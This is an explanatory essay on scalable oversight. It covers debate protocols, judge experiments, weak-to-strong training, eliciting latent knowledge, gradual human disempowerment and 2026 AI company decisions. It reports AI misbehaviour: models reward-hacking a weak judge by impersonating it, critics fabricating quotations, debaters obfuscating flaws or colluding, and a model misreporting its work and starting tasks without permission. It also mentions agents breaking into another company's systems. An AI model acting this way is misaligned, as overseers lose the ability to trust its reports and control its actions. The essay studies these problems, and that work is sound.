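Halving lets two debaters quickly narrow down even a very long argument. They could find the one disputed step in an ordinary argument of about 17 million steps, as many as the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has lines, in about 25 rounds, because 25 halvings are enough for up to 33 million steps. But Alice has to state what the first half of her argument establishes, and the judge has to see that this claim and the second half together give the conclusion. With the primes, the judge only had to add. If the halfway claim uses concepts the judge has never learned, she can't tell whether the two halves fit together, and Bob may not be able to explain it to her in a few sentences.

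### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob also has to know which half contains the mistake. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this, which is now called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example about factors.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number has factors, but there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but not which one, so he has to guess. In an argument with 17 million steps, his chance of finding the one bad step by guessing would be about one in 17 million,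 and the judge would almost certainly see him attack a step that was fine.

Here Bob could try to teach the judge the quick test instead. But in an argument about a vaccine, he might have good reason to doubt the conclusion and no short way to show why. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also came up naturally in Barnes's experiments, so the problem isn't confined to number theory.

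Their solution lets Bob win without finding the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into a few smaller claims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how probable each one is. Alice then picks one where she thinks he is wrong and says whether his figure is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob was, as long as she got the direction right.

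If Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges, Bob can say that each has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range she picks probably doesn't contain it, and Bob's figure is off by only ten percentage points. After another split, he will be off by about one point. Alice earns very little, and Bob has already told the judge that her original claim is false.

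Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this without much more computing power than Alice. But in their bound, each extra claim in a round multiplies his work by roughly eight, so Alice can split an argument into only a few pieces at a time.

The harder problem is that Bob can also cast doubt on arguments that are correct. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*. This means that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

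ρ × ε

where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that most of them do. Here ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being overturned, her claim has at most a 4% chance of changing. But if her argument needs a hundred claims to be true at once, ρ is 100, and the same 1% could be enough to sink it.

Alice loses if she has no stable argument, even when she is right. This is sensible for safety arguments, since people probably shouldn't rely on an argument that depends on a hundred separate assumptions. The drawback is more serious for research, because a long chain of reasoning can be correct and still fail the test. A vaccine plan would do better if several independent lines of evidence supported it.

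Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that the original version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. The July 2026 version corrects the definition.

### Debates in front of real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people. Across five experiments, 507 participants judged statements about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (hypothetical life built from mirror images of ordinary molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The team balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

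Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges questioned a single copy of Claude, which argued for an assigned answer, true or not. This didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that debate also worked better in earlier experiments than a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

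The improvement is real but modest. Guessing would have given 50%, so the judges who read a debate started below chance, and after reading it they still got more than four in ten answers wrong. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but letting them discuss the question afterwards added nothing. These judges also faced a much smaller gap than the funder might. They lacked facts that a specialist could have told them, and they would probably have understood the answer once told.

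AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain the difference. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of that model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, a measure out of 100 that here gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

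| Debater | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |

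Debate helped across the two largest gaps in problem-solving ability, but also across the smallest, where a simpler prompt gave a gain of 7.3 points. The size of the gap therefore doesn't predict the benefit. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of simply accepting them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

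The first row is the most encouraging result for weak judges, since a model that could solve only one puzzle in eight made good use of a critic that could solve five in eight. But a judge can test an objection to a puzzle solution against the examples that come with the puzzle, while the funder has no such examples for a ten-year vaccine plan. Almost all the benefit also came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Debate therefore needs less computation, but these experiments didn't test the long exchanges that the theory mostly relies on.

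### Training against a weaker judge

Debate may matter more during training, when a system has thousands of chances to learn what its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments pretending to be the judge or a critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every answer. The judge gave the model higher scores even as its accuracy fell.

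When the team trained a critic alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed high as training continued. Accuracy reached 77.3% with an answer key instead of the judge, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The lasting accuracy is more useful than the two extra points, because someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

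The critic also learned to fool the judge. At first it won almost every debate by writing at great length. The team stopped this by limiting it to 150 words, but that limit also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle mistake. When the team then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and restricting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution it was attacking. Letting the model reply brought its accuracy almost back to the level it had reached with the stronger judge.

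The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself, so the model it supervised was only about eight points ahead. Kenton and colleagues warn that people overseeing superhuman AI might encounter quite different failures. They also note that developers may use each generation of AI to judge the next, in which case a small gap would be realistic.

### How far the gap can stretch

A method that works for one gap in ability between judge and advisers may not work for another. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers try to resolve their disagreement together instead of debating. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but debate did better with two stronger judges, by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from a single pair of advisers.

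In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what happens as the gap between the judge and the system being judged grows. They measured the gap in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for every one she loses. On three of their four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at misleading a judge as debaters, which is good news for debate. They then modelled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted system checks a stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. With a total gap of 400 points, debate succeeded only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin.

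That estimate assumes that the trends fitted to older models will continue and that the debaters really compete. Two advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. A 400-point gap also isn't huge. AlphaGo Zero's rating is more than 1,200 points above any human Go player's, although ratings for Go and for language models aren't directly comparable.

Judges are also likely to miss faults in work they couldn't have done. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to look for science solutions that reach the correct answer by a shortcut, such as narrowing down the number by trial and error. Most of the judges' remaining mistakes were shortcuts they overlooked on problems they couldn't solve themselves. Checking each step wasn't a good substitute, because a shortcut may contain no wrong steps.

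### Students who surpass their teacher

Developers could hope that a strong system learns to do the task correctly from a judge who is often wrong, instead of trying to make the judge more accurate. Burns and colleagues explored this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training strong models on answers from weaker ones.

Suppose a weak judge labels 1,000 research plans as good or bad and gets 800 right. A strong model that copied her perfectly would also be right 80% of the time. But the model may already have learned from its earlier training what makes a plan good. In that case, her labels only need to show it what to judge, and it might then judge more accurately than she does.

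If her 200 mistakes are random, they contain no simple rule for the model to learn. But if she tends to approve bad plans that cite famous scientists, the model can match her labels more closely by learning to cite famous scientists. Tao's remarks suggest that people's mistakes will often follow a pattern, because convincing writing misleads many of us in the same way.

Theoretical work also suggests that the teacher limits how well the student can do. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the main constraints are the quality of the weak model and the training goal, and that a strong model trained for too long will start to fit its teacher's errors. Researchers need to know the right answers to tell whether a student has surpassed its teacher, so they can test this when the teacher is a weak model, but not when no person can answer the questions.

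### The diamond in the vault

A strong system might know the right answer and still give a different one. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could get a system to tell them what it knows.

In the version in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, you keep a diamond in a vault full of cameras, and an AI system predicts extremely well what the cameras will show over the next hour. It might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. You would like to ask the system which explanation is true.

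You could train the system to answer questions about the diamond by asking about cases where you already know what happened. But it could get all of these right either by reporting what it has worked out or by reporting what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two methods give different answers only when the cameras fool you, and in those cases you would reward the wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that this training does not favor telling the truth over telling you what you think is true.

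The same thing could happen with the vaccine. Suppose the plan measures success by antibody levels in children's blood, and the system predicts that these will rise but just as many children will die. If its training rewarded answers that the funder found believable, it might tell her that the trial will succeed. A second system could expose this in a debate if it could point to something she can check, such as an earlier vaccine that raised antibody levels without saving lives. The debate doesn't help her if only the two systems can understand the evidence.

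*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. In its example of an AI guarding a diamond, the system may not represent the diamond as a single object, and people may not know which of its internal quantities correspond to "the diamond is still there". Teaching people some of the machine's concepts might help, but they would need to be sure they had learned the right ones.

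Christiano thinks a partial solution would make a large difference. In the summary of a talk that Gerlach listed on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says he will argue that we would be much of the way towards deploying powerful AI safely even if people could get at a system's knowledge only in straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what it knows or how to put it into words. Whether a vaccine will save children's lives is that kind of question. The funder can understand the answer without following the biology, but she still needs a way to tell whether the system is giving its actual prediction or an answer it has learned she will believe.

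## Do people keep the power to direct what they no longer produce?

The funder can refuse to pay for a vaccine plan that she can't judge. People in charge of science have often been in her position. Few health ministers could run the experiments they pay for, and few shareholders in a drug company could do its chemistry. If they can direct work they couldn't do themselves, perhaps people can also direct AI researchers.

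### How Congress stopped a collider

In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it. Few of the members who voted could have explained the physics, but four things allowed them to decide.

1. The project had a stated goal, a machine of a certain power at a certain price.
2. Members could observe how it was going, and the estimated cost had more than doubled.
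3. They had rival advisers. Philip Anderson, a Nobel Prize winner who worked in another branch of physics, argued against the collider.
4. They could dismiss the project by cutting off its money.

Congress had the power to direct the research, even if it made a mistake, as many physicists still think.

Stating a goal should work at least as well with an AI system as with a person, because the system can read every instruction and has no career to protect. Problems arise from what the instructions leave out. A laboratory director knows without being told that she mustn't break into another organisation's computers, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's during a test.

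Observing outcomes gets harder as research gets faster. Congress votes on a budget once a year, and if AI systems did ten years of work between votes, members might hear about a dangerous project only after it had finished. Congress could require the systems to stop and report at set points, though this would slow the research somewhat.

Rival advisers are useful when they have a reason to disagree. Anderson's field competed with the collider for money, so he had reason to look for its weaknesses. Copies of one AI model don't compete unless somebody sets them up to, and they may all make the same mistake. A government could ask another company's system for a second opinion, although systems trained in similar ways might still make the same mistakes.

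Switching off a program is simpler than laying off the collider's staff of about 2,000, but the rest of American science carried on without the collider. If a country's hospitals and power stations relied on the same AI systems as its laboratories, officials could perhaps replace one system with another but might not be able to do without AI altogether. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, warns that people could also lose the skills they would need to take back control.

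The comparison with Congress is therefore encouraging as long as people can choose among several AI systems and manage without any one of them. It also depends on Congress answering to the public, which may be harder to preserve.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People deliberately control them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to work and think for them, so they have a reason to keep people reasonably content. We rarely notice this second reason because no society has ever been without it.

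A government that wants a new weapon needs scientists to design it, workers whose taxes pay for it and soldiers to use it. If enough of them refuse, the government has to change its plans, whatever the result of the last election. If AI systems did all this work, citizens could still vote against the weapon, but they could no longer force the government to change its plans by striking or resigning.

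Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to drift away from what people want as the institutions need them less. AI could also make existing faults worse. For example, a media company that earns money by making its readers angry could use AI to make them angrier.

Changes in the economy, culture and the state can reinforce one another. Suppose a public agency that funds medical research finds that AI systems do the work more cheaply than universities. It closes university laboratories and pays the companies that supply the systems, and those companies spend some of the money lobbying for rules that suit them. Fewer families now know a scientist, and AI systems write most of what people read about medicine, so fewer voters notice what the agency is doing. The agency then has even less reason to ask patients which diseases matter to them, although the patients have kept all their legal rights.

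Patients in this example lose their influence because each person chooses the cheaper or better option. Nobody wants that outcome, and no AI system disobeys an order. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the same process in companies, which replace human managers "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority" but because keeping them would put the company at a disadvantage.

People could begin to lose this power while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. Such a team may win because its work is cheaper or better than that of people working alone, even if the work no longer reflects what its human members value. For example, a scientist could keep signing papers whose priorities came mostly from her AI system.

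Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential risk because they think the loss could be permanent. People without influence might eventually be unable to secure even the resources they need to survive. An existential catastrophe can also be the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future, even if people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes survivors as permanently disempowered if they lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. They could meet both conditions and still be numerous and rich. A country that could still vote to reopen its laboratories wouldn't meet the second, however little its citizens currently influence research.

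### The passage that troubled Bill Joy

People worried about this kind of drift long before today's AI systems existed. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage that had troubled him in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage's author expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually, running society would be too complicated for people, and they would depend on the machines so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide". The author doubted that people would hand over power on purpose or that machines would seize it.

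Readers of Kurzweil's book learn only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called his actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

Kaczynski thought people would lose control because the decisions would become too difficult for them, while *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions would have less reason to listen to people. Both could happen at once. Kaczynski also described a second possibility, in which a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and everyone else becomes superfluous. Some critics today think this is more likely.

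Joy wanted people to give up research on the most dangerous technologies, especially those that can copy themselves. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. That plan is reasonable for the early stages, but if people come to depend on machines for every important decision, there may be nobody left who can oversee them.

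### Property, votes and good advice

Tom Davidson argues in detail against the theory in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that competition could take power away from most people, but doubts that it would take power from everyone unless AI systems were also misaligned.

Davidson's first argument is about property, which people can own without being useful. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers earn $58 and owners receive $42, roughly the recent American split. If AI then does all the work and output rises to $1,000, the owners receive all $1,000. Since the owners are people, humanity as a whole loses nothing. Davidson adds that even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. But workers who own nothing, who used to share the $58, now get none of the $1,000 unless somebody gives it to them.

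Property also depends on a state that protects it. This has always been true, but today a woman who loses her savings can still get a job, and in a fully automated economy she couldn't. Owners can also keep legal title but lose control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends the money.

The example of kings also helps the critics, because kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I was executed in 1649 after a civil war, and a revolution drove out his son James II in 1688. If people could lose power to AI only through a similar defeat, they would at least have a chance to fight back.

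The right to vote, like the right to own property, doesn't depend on being useful. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians compete for their support. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people live among workers whom the state still needs, and that most of those workers expect to retire. There has not yet been a democracy in which hardly anyone worked.

Countries that depend on oil may be the closest comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, argues that the governments of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman have little incentive to look after their people because most government revenue comes from oil. It also claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia is a better warning than the paper suggests, because many of its citizens live comfortably but none can vote the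 government out.

Norway also became rich from oil, but it was already a democracy, and Norwegians kept their influence. They also kept working, so their experience doesn't show how a state would treat voters whose work it didn't need. Still, Norway's example supports the paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments depend on workers.

Davidson's other main argument is that people could ask AI systems for advice. If the systems were truthful, a president or chief executive who was about to lose power would find out in time to act. He thinks only dozens of people control the leading countries and AI companies, so they could probably agree to stop. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

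But it matters whose behalf an aligned system acts on. The medical agency's AI might faithfully help the agency get a bigger budget even if patients would prefer different priorities. Patients could use their own AI advisers, but the agency might have no reason to listen to them. An agreement among a few dozen leaders would mainly protect those leaders. The leaders might also fail to reach one, because people can disagree about how to divide the gains from a deal even when they would all benefit.

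Kulveit and colleagues are also less confident that people would coordinate in time, because people coordinate through governments, markets and the media, and they would be gradually losing influence over these institutions. Davidson replies that a gradual problem is easier to study and fix as it develops, and that people could use AI to help, but this depends on people noticing before the change becomes irreversible.

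Davidson also tries to build the strongest version of the theory he doubts. In his scenario, about 20 companies develop leading AI systems, and hundreds of others adapt them for customers. Most people prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Truthful systems remain available, but the people who want them are less eager to build AI companies or hand over decisions, so they gradually lose influence. This could happen without any AI seeking power, as long as people keep buying advice they like to hear. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

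Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as organised resistance. People also react to what they expect. If depositors believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*, before the technology arrives.

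This is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which people lose power without a fight, but it doesn't show that they would win. People organise most easily against a visible event, such as a mass layoff, and there may never be one if a research agency slowly loses interest in its patients.

In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett objects on moral grounds, suggesting that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and most people don't regret it. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, many of whom had previously held very little. The comparison works only if AI systems have interests that matter morally, and even then people would have lost the self-determination that Heidari and Mohseni defend.

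### What the companies did in 2026

For now, people can stop AI development, at least inside the companies that do it. OpenAI, for example, paused for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The company said it was prepared to slow down again if it couldn't guarantee enough control and safety, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт.

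In September 2026 OpenAI called off the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed safety tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). The model wrote better than its predecessors and needed less human help with long tasks. But it misreported what it had done more often than the previous version, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by InfoCity (*OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности*, 2026). It also sometimes started tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

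OpenAI gave up a more capable product by refusing. Its staff could make this decision because they had tests that caught the model misreporting its own work. A manager who relied on the model's reports might have approved the model.

The refusal was also limited, since OpenAI still plans to use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training and for new models in the GPT-6 series. It also paused the training of its most advanced models, but InfoCity notes that this pause didn't affect GPT-6.1 Astra. In each case the company was deciding about its own work, and the people a dangerous model might have harmed had no say.

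A company that can stop may still be unwilling to promise that it will. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its precautions for more capable models. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. There is a case for this, since the world may be no safer if a careful company stops while a careless one continues. But the exception makes the pledge weakest when competition is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to drop human checks.

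In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can bring in evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but that alone doesn't slow anyone down. If an evaluator finds that a model is dangerous, the company still decides what to do about it unless a law or contract lets the evaluator stop the training.

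### Knowing when to say no

Such an evaluator would have information without authority. People who direct AI research could instead keep the right to say no but lose the ability to know when to use it. That right alone is *formal authority*, and it becomes *informed authority* when people also have enough independent information to use it sensibly.

Suppose the trustees of a malaria foundation vote on 1,000 AI-written research proposals a year, and 20 of them would do serious harm. If the trustees can't tell which ones and reject 20 at random, they will stop an average of 0.4 harmful proposals and nearly 20 good ones. They would probably do better to approve everything, but then their votes would have no effect on which research is done.

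Suppose an independent evaluator flags 15 of the 20 harmful proposals and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 good ones. The trustees then need to look closely at only 64 proposals. Even if they rejected all 64, they would stop three-quarters of the harmful proposals and lose only 5% of the good ones. Their legal powers are the same in both cases, but the evaluator's information lets them use those powers to protect people.

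The trustees can decide without following the science, as a town does when it votes on a chemical plant, but they need advice from someone who doesn't depend on the AI system that wrote the proposals. They could lose that advice without anyone deciding to take it away. The last scientist on the board might retire, for example, and the others might start relying on the system's own summaries. After several years without an obvious disaster, paying for an outside evaluator might seem wasteful.

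An outsider would find it hard to tell this board from a good one. If trustees never reject anything, the proposals may all be excellent, or the trustees may be unable to spot a bad one. The foundation could find out by secretly including a few deliberately harmful proposals, much as airports test their security staff by sending fake weapons through the scanners. It could also switch the AI system off for a week each year to see whether its staff can still manage without it.
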